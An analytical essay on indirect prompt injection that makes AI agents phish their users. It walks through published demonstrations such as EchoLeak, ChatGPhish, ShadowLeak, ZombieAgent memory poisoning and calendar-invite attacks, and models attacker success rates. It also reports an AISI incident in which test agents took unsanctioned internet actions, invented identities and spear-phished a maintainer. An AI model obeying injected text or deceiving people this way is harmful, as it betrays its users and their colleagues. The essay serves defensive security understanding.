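# Prompt injection that turns an AI agent into a phishing channel

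## Prompt injection, and agents that can write to people

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker writes instructions into text that the model will process, and the model acts on them as though they came from its user. The harm depends on what the software can do. A chatbot without tools can give a bad answer. An assistant that reads a user's email and sends messages on their behalf can also ask the user for a password, direct them to a false login page, or ask a colleague to approve a payment. The attacker can then deceive people through an assistant they use every day.

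### How outside text enters the prompt

An agent is a language model that can use tools on someone's behalf, for example to read a mailbox or send messages. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that an agent keeps track of earlier turns, carries out plans over several steps, and changes things outside itself through its tools. The person it works for is its user. Anyone who reads a message it writes is a recipient, often including the user.

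The model in an AI agent only produces text. When a task requires the mailbox, the model writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software then fetches the messages and adds their contents to the prompt, which is all the text the model works from. The model continues from the longer prompt with another request or an answer. After a few rounds, the prompt contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, and a good deal of text written by people neither of them knows.

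Developers label the parts of a model's input and train the model to give the user's words more weight than a stranger's. This influences what the model does but doesn't guarantee it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by telling the database in advance which part is the command, so that it never runs the rest. A language model can't enforce such a division because it processes all of its text the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection completely, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer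 security, a confused deputy is a program with more authority than the attacker, who gets it to use that authority on his behalf. The term fits an assistant that can send mail as its user.

In direct prompt injection, the user types the injected text, for instance by telling a translation model to stop translating and write something else. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the agent will read later, so he never has to use the system himself. The agent follows these instructions even though its user never gave them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's model to approve him. An injected instruction is text from an attacker that an agent treats as a command.

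Such text need not look like a command. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble ordinary persuasion. The article reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025, a bland follow-up about a restructuring with a task for the reader's assistant placed below the action items. In testing it worked half the time, but the test covered only that email and one broad user request, which told ChatGPT to read the day's mail and check every source on a topic.

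### An assistant in an office

Suppose Ruth works in a firm's purchasing department. Her AI assistant reads her mail and calendar and can message her and her colleagues, including Owen in accounts, who pays the firm's suppliers. An outsider who knows Ruth's address sends her an email containing an injected instruction.

| Party | Can read | Can write to |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth (user and recipient) | Her mail and calendar, and whatever the agent writes to her | Anyone |
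| The agent | Ruth's mail and calendar, strangers' emails included | Ruth, in a chat window; her colleagues, from her account |
| Owen (recipient) | His own mail, including messages from Ruth's account | Ruth and anyone else |
| The outsider (attacker) | Nothing inside the firm, only what comes back to him | Ruth, by email |

On Monday morning, Ruth asks the agent what needs her attention. The agent uses its mail tool to retrieve the weekend's messages, including one from the outsider. If Ruth opens that email herself, she sees what looks like a routine note from a supplier. The email also contains a paragraph of instructions for the agent further down, perhaps in text her mail program doesn't display. If the attack works, the agent's summary includes the outsider's false warning that her access to the purchasing system expires today and that she must confirm her login.

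Ruth sees a line in her assistant's summary, but she doesn't see which email it came from unless the agent tells her, and the outsider can ask the agent to leave that out. In another version, the agent writes to Owen that a supplier has changed its bank details, and he sees the message as coming from Ruth. The outsider sees nothing until somebody types a password into his page or sends him money.

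Security engineers describe such a path by its source, where untrusted content enters, and its sink, the action through which the system can do harm. The source here is Ruth's inbox. OpenAI lists sending information to a third party, following a link and using a tool as typical sinks. The agent's channels to Owen and to Ruth both belong on that list. Ruth's firm could stop the agent from writing to Owen, or have Ruth approve each message first. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes this kind of confirmation before an agent sends email. The firm can't remove the channel to Ruth, however, because she needs it to use the assistant.

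### Phishing, credentials and what only a person can give

Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving up information or taking a harmful action. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a password as the example in its glossary entry *social engineering*. OpenAI applies the term to prompt injection too, because the attacker misleads a model much as a con man misleads a clerk. The comparison is useful to designers, but it combines two events that are separate in Ruth's case. The outsider's text steers the agent, then the agent's message deceives Ruth, and either step can fail without the other.

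Phishing is social engineering by a message that poses as legitimate, usually to obtain credentials or money. NIST's glossary entry *phishing* collects several definitions, whose differences mattered little before agents. The broadest covers tricking people into disclosing sensitive personal information by deceptive computer-based means, which includes the false item in Ruth's summary. The narrowest requires a counterfeit of the service that checks her login. It covers a link to a false login page, but arguably not an agent that just asks her to type the password into the chat. Other definitions require the sender to pose as a reputable person or business. Ruth's assistant isn't posing as anyone, since the message does come from it, but the message misleads her about whose purpose it serves. The broad definition is the better guide here because the loss to Ruth is the same in each case.

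In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one target. NCSC's *Phishing attacks* describes attackers who use facts about a company or its staff to make their messages more persuasive. An outsider has to search for such facts, but the agent can already read Ruth's private history, meaning the mail, chats, files, calendar entries and stored memories it can access.

In ordinary usage, a credential is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, a one-time code, or a session token, which is the data that keeps a browser logged in. NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity uses the word more strictly, for the record that ties an "authenticator", such as a password, to a person. The ordinary usage fits phishing better because a phisher will take anything that gets him in.

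An attacker who controls an agent still has a reason to deceive people, because the agent may have access to only some of what he wants. Sending him information that the agent holds or can read is exfiltration, while asking a person for information that the agent does not hold is solicitation. If Ruth's bank emails her its one-time codes, an agent that reads her mail can exfiltrate one. If the code appears only on her phone, somebody has to get Ruth to hand it over. Somebody also has to get Ruth to reveal a password she has memorised, or Owen to approve a payment.

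### Cases that look similar

Criminals also phish the agent itself, which doesn't require a person to read anything the agent writes. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes a live website that posed as documentation for a Python code library. Hidden text presented a $3 licence fee as a routine step towards an access key, so that a coding agent might pay it in order to finish its task. Zscaler, a security vendor, built its own agent with browsing and payment tools and tested it on the site with 26 models. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The vendor ran this test in a sandbox with no real funds and no spending limit, so it is not evidence that any agent in real use has paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page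 demanded, and the page showed the same payment options to human visitors.

A second site Zscaler found is closer to Ruth's situation. It imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing models to treat the false address as authoritative. When the models could compare the fake with the genuine site, none of the 26 accepted it. Without that comparison, GPT-5.4 rated the fake as legitimate in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in another. An agent that passes such a verdict on to a user who wants to log in is sending her to a phishing page.

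An attacker can exfiltrate data through an AI assistant without deceiving anyone. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. The vendor Aim Security discovered the flaw and built the working demonstration. In the attack, an outsider emails an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot a work question, Copilot draws on the email along with internal material and places confidential details in the web address of an image. Her software loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker without her clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before Aim published it, and reported no sign that anyone had exploited it. Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attack did not require an agent that can write to third parties.

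The boundary is not always this clear. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. The assistant could already read the data the attacker wanted, but the attacker could get it out only if the user clicked a link that contained it.

Exfiltration also seems to be what most attackers try. OpenAI writes that in the attacks it sees against ChatGPT, attackers most often try to send a secret from the conversation to a third party, and that most of the attempts it knows of fail. OpenAI gives no counts and can only describe attacks it has noticed on its own product, but its account is a reason not to assume that injected requests for passwords are already common.

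A criminal can also ask a language model to write a convincing invoice reminder and then send it himself. Chu leaves phishing automation by human misusers out of the survey because a separate literature covers it. That separation makes sense, since the criminal here is the model's user and the model does what its user asks. He gains fluent text in quantity, but his email still comes from outside Ruth's firm, from an address she doesn't know or one he has forged, and is subject to whatever filters the firm applies to strangers. Injection instead lets him reach Ruth through a sender she already deals with.

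Agents can also deceive people without any prompt injection. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), the agent's methods included a second account posing as another person who endorsed the change, and targeted emails that the report calls "spear-phishing".

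Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI had, however, deliberately left internet access open and had the developers' cyber-misuse filters switched off, and in a number of runs a faulty task description led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within its limits. AISI does not claim to know how far the agent registered that it was dealing with real people. For present purposes the missing element is an attacker. The deception grew out of a task that the agent's own operators had set, so a defence that looks for planted text would have found none behind it. (The same agent did try to plant injected instructions for other coding agents, which put it in the outsider's position.)

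### The argument

The case for worrying about Ruth's assistant comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Injected text can steer the agent.
2. The agent reaches people through a channel they read.
3. They believe it more readily than they would believe a stranger.

So a steered agent can be a more effective phisher than an outsider.

Premise 1 is well supported as a claim about what can happen. Reddy and Gujral mention that researchers got Bing Chat to phish its own users as early as 2023, and EchoLeak worked on a widely used commercial product. But the premise does not always hold, since 22 of the 26 models Zscaler tested did not pay. Premise 2 is nearly true by definition for Ruth, while for Owen it depends on what her firm lets the agent send.

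Most of the disagreement should be about premise 3. It is a claim about people, so testing models cannot settle it. The AISI case is not very relevant either, because the agent there wrote to its targets as a stranger. The conclusion also depends on an unstated step, that Ruth's trust in her assistant extends to the harmful request. She may take its word on the time of a meeting and still balk when it asks for her password.

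There is a further gap between the conclusion and an attacker's actual choice. The conclusion compares an agent that is already under his influence with an outsider. The attacker has to get it there first. Write *s* for the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the injected instruction asks. Write *a* for the chance that a person complies with the steered agent's message, and *o* for the chance that she complies with the same request in an outsider's email, counting in both cases the messages that never reach her. Then, for each email he sends, injection beats ordinary phishing only if

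*s* × *a* > *o*.

As an invented example, if 2 people in 100 fall for the outsider's email and 20 in 100 fall for the assistant's message, injection works better for the attacker only if it steers the agent more than one time in ten. If the assistant is only twice as persuasive as the outsider, injection has to succeed more than half the time. The inequality leaves out the consequences of a failed attempt for the attacker, which may be minor if nobody notices it. It also leaves out the option of combining the two routes, since a single email could carry both a lure for Ruth and an instruction for her agent.

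## How injected text comes to decide what an agent says

The success rate *s* in that inequality depends on several events, few of which the outsider controls. Ruth's mail system has to accept his email, her agent has to read it, the model has to act on it, and the effect has to last until the agent writes to someone.

### From the inbox to the message

Planting the text is usually the easiest step. For email, the outsider needs Ruth's address and a message that gets past her spam filter. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which introduced indirect prompt injection, lists other routes, such as a web page that a search tool will find, or a snippet that the user copies from the attacker's site and pastes into the chat. For *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair put instructions in the titles of calendar invitations and sent them to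 their own accounts, which they had connected to Google's Gemini assistants. (One of the three works for SafeBreach, a security vendor.) A stranger's invitation doesn't always reach the calendar, because Google lets people accept only invitations from senders they know or show only those they have answered.

The agent then has to read the text while doing something Ruth asked for. It will probably open the outsider's email if she asks it to go through the weekend's mail, but it may never do so if she asks when Thursday's meeting starts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advises users against very broad requests for this reason. Text that the agent can access may still not reach the model. Greshake and colleagues planted instructions for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, in code, and the attack was much less effective inside larger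 applications, where Copilot's software selects the fragments that the model sees.

Next, the model has to treat the outsider's words as instructions. OpenAI has published a case close to Ruth's. The company trained a model to look for weaknesses in Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. This automated attacker placed an email in a user's inbox telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, treated it as authoritative and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply. A real attacker would probably want the agent to finish the user's task as well, since a missing reply could lead the user to investigate. He would also have a harder job than OpenAI's attacker, which could read the agent's private reasoning and test each attempt in a simulator. OpenAI used the attack to train a more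 resistant version of the agent.

An injected instruction can produce a harmful message later in the conversation because the email containing it stays in the prompt. Greshake and colleagues found that in most of their tests the model followed the injected instruction throughout the session. They suspected that the model's own earlier answers, which also stay in the prompt, might help keep it following the instruction.

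An attacker can exploit the delay. In one demonstration by Nassi and colleagues, the user asks Gemini about his meetings and then thanks it. Gemini recommends an investment chosen by the attacker, with a link, only after the thanks. In another, Gemini switches on a boiler after the user thanks it. Google had built the assistant so that the component reading the calendar could not start the one controlling the home. But the calendar component passed its output, including the planted text, to the model that coordinates them both, and that model acted on it a turn later. After the researchers reported the attacks in February 2025, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected text.

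Finally, a person has to read a message that serves the outsider's purpose. The application must display the message with any link intact, and the wording must suit the conversation.

These conditions multiply. Write *d* for the chance that the email arrives, *r* for the chance that the agent then reads it, *f* for the chance that the model follows what it has read, and *k* for the chance that the effect lasts into a message. Then

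*s* = *d* × *r* × *f* × *k*.

With made-up values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the outsider succeeds about one time in five, although a laboratory test of *f* alone would report 50%. Published tests often measure something close to *f*. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) say explicitly in *Beyond Instruction Override* that their attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so they pair each attack with a task that leads the agent to the decision the attacker wants to influence. However, an email that fails at first may still succeed later, because it stays in the mailbox, where the agent may find it another day.

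### Bing Chat in 2023

Earlier work had assumed direct prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues tested indirect injection on mock applications they built and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat could appear in a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it read whatever page was open. The researchers put their instructions in hidden comments on pages stored on their own computer, and played the user themselves.

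One instruction was to get the user's real name. The researchers had in mind a government trying to identify journalists or whistleblowers. In the session they print, the user asks about tomorrow's weather. Bing Chat answers, then asks about his plans for the day and his work. When he says he is a journalist, it expresses interest in his subjects and asks whether he writes under a pen name. After he shares a name, it thanks him for his trust and offers a link to an exclusive community, with an access code supposedly generated from his name. When he asks what the link is, it tells him how much the community could help his career.

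The researchers told the model to persuade the user without raising suspicion. They did not suggest any techniques or topics, so the small talk, flattery and follow-up questions came from the model. If the user withheld his name at first, the model could ask again later.

In another test they instructed Bing Chat to convince the user that he had won an Amazon gift card and had to verify his account to claim it. They supplied the false story as well as the goal, but the model added that the offer would soon expire and urged the user to hurry. When they instructed it only to get the user to follow a link, it invented an urgent security update for his browser.

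This matters for Ruth's case because the outsider doesn't know what she will be discussing with her agent when it finds his email. A human phisher who writes in advance has to guess, but if an injected instruction states only a goal, the agent can fit the request to the conversation and respond if she hesitates.

Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often the injected instructions steered the model or how often its messages deceived people. Nobody outside the team read the messages, and the researchers concede that the model sometimes pushed its links blatantly or told obvious falsehoods. They report that the instructions were easy to write and often worked at the first attempt, but Microsoft has long since replaced the system they tested, and developers have since trained their models against such attacks. The tests showed that a model could improvise a deception from a short brief,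 but not how readily a current model would follow one.

### Instructions that outlast the conversation

Starting a new chat normally clears the outsider's text from the prompt. But many assistants save notes about their users to memory and add them to later conversations, so an attacker who gets an instruction into those notes doesn't need the agent to find his email again.

Greshake and colleagues tried an early version on one of their mock applications, a GPT-4 chat program with a simple note store. In the first session, the program read a planted instruction and saved part of it as a note. The researchers then reset the program, and it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up their last conversation. It then read the note and followed the attacker's instruction again, which in this harmless test was to talk like a pirate.

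*ZombieAgent* describes a test on ChatGPT by Radware, a security vendor that sells protection for agents. OpenAI had tried to keep memory apart from outside content by preventing ChatGPT from using memory in a chat once it had used a connection to a service such as Gmail. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then open the mailbox.

The attack began when the user shared a file containing instructions that made ChatGPT store two rules in its memory. The first rule was to look up a particular email from the attacker whenever the user wrote anything, and to follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in new chats. Because the task was in the email rather than in memory, the attacker could presumably change it by sending a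 new email.

Radware mainly used this access to leak data, which requires no message to anyone. But it also decided what ChatGPT told the user, by altering a stored medical history so that the assistant gave harmful advice. According to Radware's timeline, it reported the flaw through the company Bugcrowd, which reproduced the attack in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the flaw that December. Radware does not report any victims.

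Businesses have tried something milder on the public to promote themselves. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button sends the visitor's assistant a request for a summary, along with a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft describes these as attempts, so the count is little evidence of how many succeeded. A phisher might want to plant a similar instruction in Ruth's assistant, since an agent that remembers his domain as trusted may later recommend his login page.

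### From commands to office requests

Early injections were often direct orders. OpenAI gives the example of someone editing a Wikipedia article to include instructions for any AI system that visits it. Models that had not been trained to resist such orders often obeyed them. These orders are easy to recognise, because ordinary documents rarely tell a computer to abandon what it was doing.

*SoK* (2026; short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a catalogue of injection techniques, includes other forms of injected text. Some text presents the attacker's task as the next step of the agent's current job. Other text addresses instructions to a human reader, without mentioning AI, and the model follows them anyway. An email asking Ruth to forward a document might work this way if her agent treated the request as addressed to it.

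The restructuring email that OpenAI published combines several of these methods. Two of its three action items are routine tasks involving job descriptions and budgets, and the third concerns an employee's name and address. Below them, the sender claims that the reader's assistant has full authority to process such records and tells it to submit the details to what he calls a compliance system.

OpenAI's text doesn't name the researchers who reported the email, but the details match an attack in Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), another of the vendor's own demonstrations. The "compliance system" was a server the attacker controlled. Radware's researchers hid the instructions from the human reader using methods such as tiny or white text. According to *ShadowLeak*, the official language was meant to get around the agent's reluctance to send personal information to an unfamiliar address. OpenAI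 has fixed the flaw.

OpenAI reports a 50% success rate, and the version of the email it published already contains the compliance story. Radware also gives a rate of about half, but for a simple instruction with a plain destination, and writes that results improved considerably once it added urgency and the compliance story. The two accounts therefore don't quite agree, and neither gives the number of trials. The user's request in OpenAI's test also asked about a new-employee process, the subject the email was written to match, so the 50% is closer to *f* than to *s*. The email made ChatGPT leak data, which is evidence that office language can steer an agent, but the researchers didn't use it to deceive a person.

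An attacker may not need to give an instruction. Zhang and colleagues at Amazon describe an agent that settles disputes for an online marketplace. The platform's record authorises a refund of $899.99, but a buyer wants $1,074.99. He can demand the larger sum, or he can mislead the agent into choosing it. He might cite a policy that doesn't exist, warn that a smaller refund will trigger a chargeback, or claim that the system can't process one. He might also say that the recorded figure leaves out a repair allowance, or state that the authorised total is $1,074.99. Most of these messages read like evidence, and any of them could lead to the same overpayment.

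### When the sender is telling the truth

Because an attack can look like an ordinary business email, a legitimate email can be mistaken for an attack. Suppose a supplier sends Ruth a revised contract and adds that her AI assistant may confirm receipt. He sincerely wants the confirmation, but his sentence comes from outside the firm and is about what an AI system may do, so it is unclear whether it counts as an injected instruction.

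In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) built test emails around a sentence much like this one. They kept the email the same while varying the delegation, meaning what the user had authorised the agent to do. In one condition, the user wants a summary of pending legal mail, so the agent should send nothing. In the other, the user asks it to confirm receipt of finalised contracts, so it should reply.

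This settles what Ruth's agent should do, but not whether the sentence is an injected instruction. If Ruth asked for a summary and the agent writes to the supplier, it has exceeded her request. That is only a mistake by the agent, because nobody has attacked her. But the outsider might send the same sentence to find out whether Ruth has an agent that acts on suggestions from strangers. He too would be glad of a reply, since he could learn this from an automatic receipt. If the agent sends one when Ruth asked only for a summary, it has followed an injected instruction, even though the wording is identical to the supplier's honest remark.

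Zhang and colleagues count outside content as an injection, whatever its wording, when it attempts to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. The supplier can decide whether he minds an automated reply, but not what gets sent from Ruth's account. His sentence is therefore fine as a statement of his own preference, and becomes a problem only if the agent treats it as permission from Ruth.

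A sender's authority has to be limited to particular decisions, however. *AgentWatcher* (2026), which describes a monitor for detecting injections, includes the sensible rule that instructions necessary for the user's task are not injections. But another of its rules clears any instruction from a source the user named, so if the task is to read Alice's email, the monitor allows whatever that email tells the agent to do. This rule is too permissive, because a criminal who had broken into the supplier's account could wait for Ruth to ask about the supplier's latest message, and use that message to make her agent write to Owen about new bank details. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) has a better rule, under which trust in a source does not authorise every instruction it contains, and any authority the user delegates stays within the limits of her task.

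Two difficulties remain even with the better rule. First, a sender can make claims about the delegation itself. In a variant of the test email, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian replace the friendly permission with an assertion that company policy has already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements. The agent may not be able to tell from the email alone whether this is true, so it would have to consult the policy or ask Ruth. Second, people delegate loosely. If Ruth tells her agent to "sort out" her mail, reasonable colleagues could disagree about whether that covers a receipt. Zhang and colleagues keep such cases out of their benchmark by having every user request either settle the disputed decision or name the record that settles it. This makes the results easier to score but leaves out some of the requests people make.

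The outsider's false warning to Ruth is easier to judge than the receipt. When she asked on Monday what needed her attention, she authorised the agent to read her mail and report on it. The agent can do that properly by telling her that an unfamiliar sender wants her to confirm her login. If it instead tells her that her access expires today, it presents a stranger's claim about her firm's system as fact. The stranger may not have needed to include an instruction, because a false statement in his email is enough to mislead her if the agent repeats it as its own.

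## Phishing the agent's own user

The outsider's warning reached Ruth as one line in a summary of her mail. He could also have had her agent show her a link or a security alert beside a genuine answer, or make a web page that collects whatever she types into it. Researchers have demonstrated each of these attacks on widely used products, though they reported no real victims in any of the demonstrations.

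### Links and alerts inside an answer

Chat assistants write their answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to turn plain text into headings, links and images. The model outputs only text, which the chat application renders with clickable links and images that load automatically. So an attacker who gets the model to repeat a link from his web page can put a working link in the conversation.

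Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes how Andi Ahmeti, a researcher at the security vendor, did this to ChatGPT in spring 2026. He added a paragraph of instructions to the description of a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Acting as the user, he then opened the page in Firefox and chose the menu option that has ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT followed its summary with a notice that someone had added a new device to the user's account, and included a link to the attacker's site. Ahmeti's instructions had presented the notice as a required part of the answer's format, so ChatGPT could follow them and still do what the user wanted. He got the same result with his own web page about Kosovo, so the attack doesn't depend on GitHub.

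In another version, the answer contained a QR code. ChatGPT's web page loaded the image from a server that Ahmeti controlled, and a user who scanned the code with a phone would have gone to the attacker's site without seeing its address on the computer.

Images also let the attacker detect when the answer is displayed. Each time it appeared, the user's browser requested the image from the attacker's server, which revealed the user's IP address, the type of browser and the time. The outsider could therefore learn that his lure had reached Ruth without waiting for a password or a payment, and could use the time to plan a follow-up email.

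Permiso doesn't report how many attempts it made or how often ChatGPT followed the instructions. Its demonstration shows that the application would display an attacker's alert as part of an answer, but not how many users would click. The attacker also has to wait for someone to visit the page and ask for a summary.

An attacker who sends a calendar invitation can choose his target. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, described earlier, Nassi and colleagues used one to make Gemini recommend an investment, with a link, after the user had thanked it for reading out his meetings. By then the user had reason to think the exchange was over, and nothing visible connected the tip with his calendar. Ahmeti's alert appeared beneath a summary of the page that caused it, so a wary user might have connected the two. The investment tip was the more unusual message, though, because account alerts are familiar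 and a chat about meetings seldom ends in investment advice.

Google changed its product after the calendar attacks, but OpenAI's response to ChatGPhish was less clear. Ahmeti reported it on 29 April 2026 through Bugcrowd, which handles outside reports of security flaws for OpenAI. OpenAI replied the next day that it couldn't reproduce the behaviour from the details he had given. He sent a fuller report on 1 May, which OpenAI eventually marked as a duplicate, suggesting that it already knew of the behaviour. On 7 May he asked OpenAI to consider the phishing and tracking more closely, and Permiso published the finding on 29 May. Хакер's *Уязвимость ChatGPhish позволяет использовать ChatGPT для фишинговых атак* (2026), an article in a Russian security magazine, adds that he got no answer about how his finding differed from the earlier report, and that OpenAI had not fixed the flaw by the time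 of publication. Neither OpenAI nor Permiso seems to have announced a fix since.

### False items in a summary

When Ruth asks for a summary of her mail, she lets the agent decide what she needs to see. If it puts the outsider's email at the top, she will probably deal with that first.

Permiso tested Microsoft Copilot's email summaries before it turned to ChatGPT; The Hacker News dates the Copilot work to March 2026. The researchers put text resembling instructions in an email, and when the user asked Copilot to summarise it, the text influenced the summary. Permiso considers web pages the broader attack surface, because email has to pass spam filters and link checks, and many employees have had training about suspicious messages. That is a fair point about delivery, but email reaches a particular person, and her assistant may read it even if she never opens it.

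Criminals have begun to send such emails, according to Barracuda, a security vendor. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that Barracuda described in October 2026. The sample email looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox in its "From" and "To" fields. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge senders by reputation. Its attachment was locked, which makes a file hard for security software to inspect, and the password was in the body of the email. Opening the attachment would have led to credential theft or malicious software.

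The email also contained hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant. If she overlooked the message, the assistant might describe it as legitimate or urgent in its summary and send her back to it. The assistant wouldn't have to ask her for anything, because the lure was already in the email.

Mascellino gives no instance of an assistant obeying the hidden text, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. So the campaign shows that attackers are trying the method, but not that it works. Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a false priority item about changing a supplier's payment details to the summary. An attacker could send that email to Owen, who pays the suppliers. He would find the change in his own assistant's list of things to do, so the attacker wouldn't need Ruth's agent.

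Putting a lure and an injection in the same email changes the attacker's arithmetic. The earlier condition, *s* × *a* > *o*, assumed that he had to choose between deceiving the person directly and going through her agent. If he tries both, and the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *o*)(1 − *s* × *a*).

An injection that usually fails can still be worth adding to a phishing email. In the invented figures used earlier, 2 people in 100 fall for the outsider's email and 20 in 100 fall for the assistant's message. If the injection steers the agent only one time in twenty, it would fool 1 person in 100 on its own, which is worse than ordinary phishing. Combined with the ordinary phishing email, it raises the total from 2 in 100 to almost 3, and the attacker only has to add a paragraph. The gain may be smaller in practice, because someone who has just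 rejected the email may also reject the assistant's version of it, and a filter may block the email because of the hidden text.

A false summary can also trick the user into approving something. The Hacker News mentions WebPromptTrap, an attack on BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent. The attacker hid instructions in a legitimate-looking article, and the agent's summary of it led the user to approve an authorisation step, which only the user could do. The developers fixed this in version 0.32.0.

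### A page built around the user's request

Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* describes the vendor's own tests on Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, in which the assistant created the fake page after the user had said what they wanted. A phisher who builds a fake shop in advance, by contrast, has to hope that the victim wants to buy something.

Radware's researchers used a shared document or an email to instruct the assistant to build a web page that suited the user's current task and contained fields the attacker had chosen beforehand. In the published example, the user asked for the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon. The assistant produced an imitation Amazon checkout with fields for an email address, a password, a delivery address and card details. It told the user that her answer was ready and gave her a link that downloaded the page to her computer as a file. When she opened the file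 and submitted the completed form, the page sent her entries to a server the researchers controlled.

This attack asked the user for her password or card number because the assistant did not have either. Radware also tested a version that stole information the assistant could already read. The assistant gathered details such as the user's home address, her workplace, and when she usually went to a café and came home. It put them in a file, which it again presented as her answer. As soon as she opened the file, it sent the details to the server. She didn't have to type anything, but she still had to click the link and open the file.

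The checkout page is the more worrying result for Ruth, because it could reach things that restricting her agent's access wouldn't protect. But to fall for it, she has to click the link, open a downloaded file, type in her details and submit them. If seven in ten users continued at each step, only about a quarter would reach the end. Some would wonder why an answer about headphones came as a file, or notice that the browser's address bar didn't show Amazon's address. Radware gives no success rate for the assistants and did not measure how people respond.

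Radware also doesn't make clear how a request for headphones led the assistant to the planted text. Presumably the document was already part of the conversation, or the assistant checked the user's mailbox while working on the request. An ordinary shopping conversation might involve neither, in which case the attack would never start.

Radware reported the attack to Microsoft on 16 January 2026 and to OpenAI, through Bugcrowd, on 31 January. Microsoft said it had passed the findings to the team responsible for the product. When Radware later repeated its tests, it could not reproduce the attack on either assistant, which it takes as a sign that the companies had closed the paths the attack used. That may be right, but a new model introduced for other reasons could have had the same effect.

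### Messages the user did not ask for

The users in these demonstrations had all asked the assistant for something first. A proactive agent can also offer help without being asked, for example when the user's mail or recent activity suggests that she needs it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a seller could exploit such an agent.

The seller in their experiments controls only the record describing his own product. He knows nothing about the user, but her agent does, so he plants instructions in the record that tell the agent to recommend the product, find reasons for it in the user's notes or memories, and offer further help with it, such as a set-up checklist. The public facts about the product stay accurate, and the product always meets the user's basic requirements. This is commercial steering rather than phishing, because nobody loses a credential.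 It is still relevant because the researchers recorded the user's final decision, while many injection tests record only what the agent does.

GPT-5 was the agent, and six language models took turns as the user. They worked through 144 decisions about shopping, travel, software and office matters, once with the seller's instructions and once without, in each of three test environments. In PARE, the agent could consult the user's notes. In TGL, a separate component decided when the agent should step in. In ProPerSim, the agent retrieved memories of earlier exchanges. With the seller's instructions, the share of decisions in which the user chose the seller's product, averaged over the six users, rose from 9.5% to 86.9% in PARE, from 15.9% to 62.8% in TGL, and from 27.0% to 60.6% in ProPerSim.

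The researchers also tried parts of the instructions separately, with GPT-5 as both agent and user. These are the shares of decisions in which the user chose the seller's product.

| What the seller's text directs the agent to do | PARE | TGL | ProPerSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.8% | 23.6% | 27.1% |
| Recommend the product | 43.8% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| Recommend it and offer further help | 34.0% | 25.7% | 45.1% |
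| Recommend it and give personal reasons | 79.9% | 51.4% | 50.7% |
| All of these | 88.2% | 56.9% | 55.6% |

The offer of further help is the study's closest test of a message that the user did not request. Adding the offer to a bare recommendation made the user less likely to choose the product in PARE and TGL, and made almost no difference in ProPerSim. Adding it to a recommendation with personal reasons gained the seller between 7 and 12 decisions out of 144, which is a small gain given that the researchers ran the experiment only once.

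The offer made more difference when the product was worse than its rivals. In a comparison that also included Claude Opus 4.6 as the user, adding the offer to the personal reasons gained the seller an average of 2.8 percentage points for better products and 17.7 points for worse ones. The second figure is more troubling because what a phisher wants is never in the user's interest. Unlike a fake login page, though, even the worse products did what the user needed.

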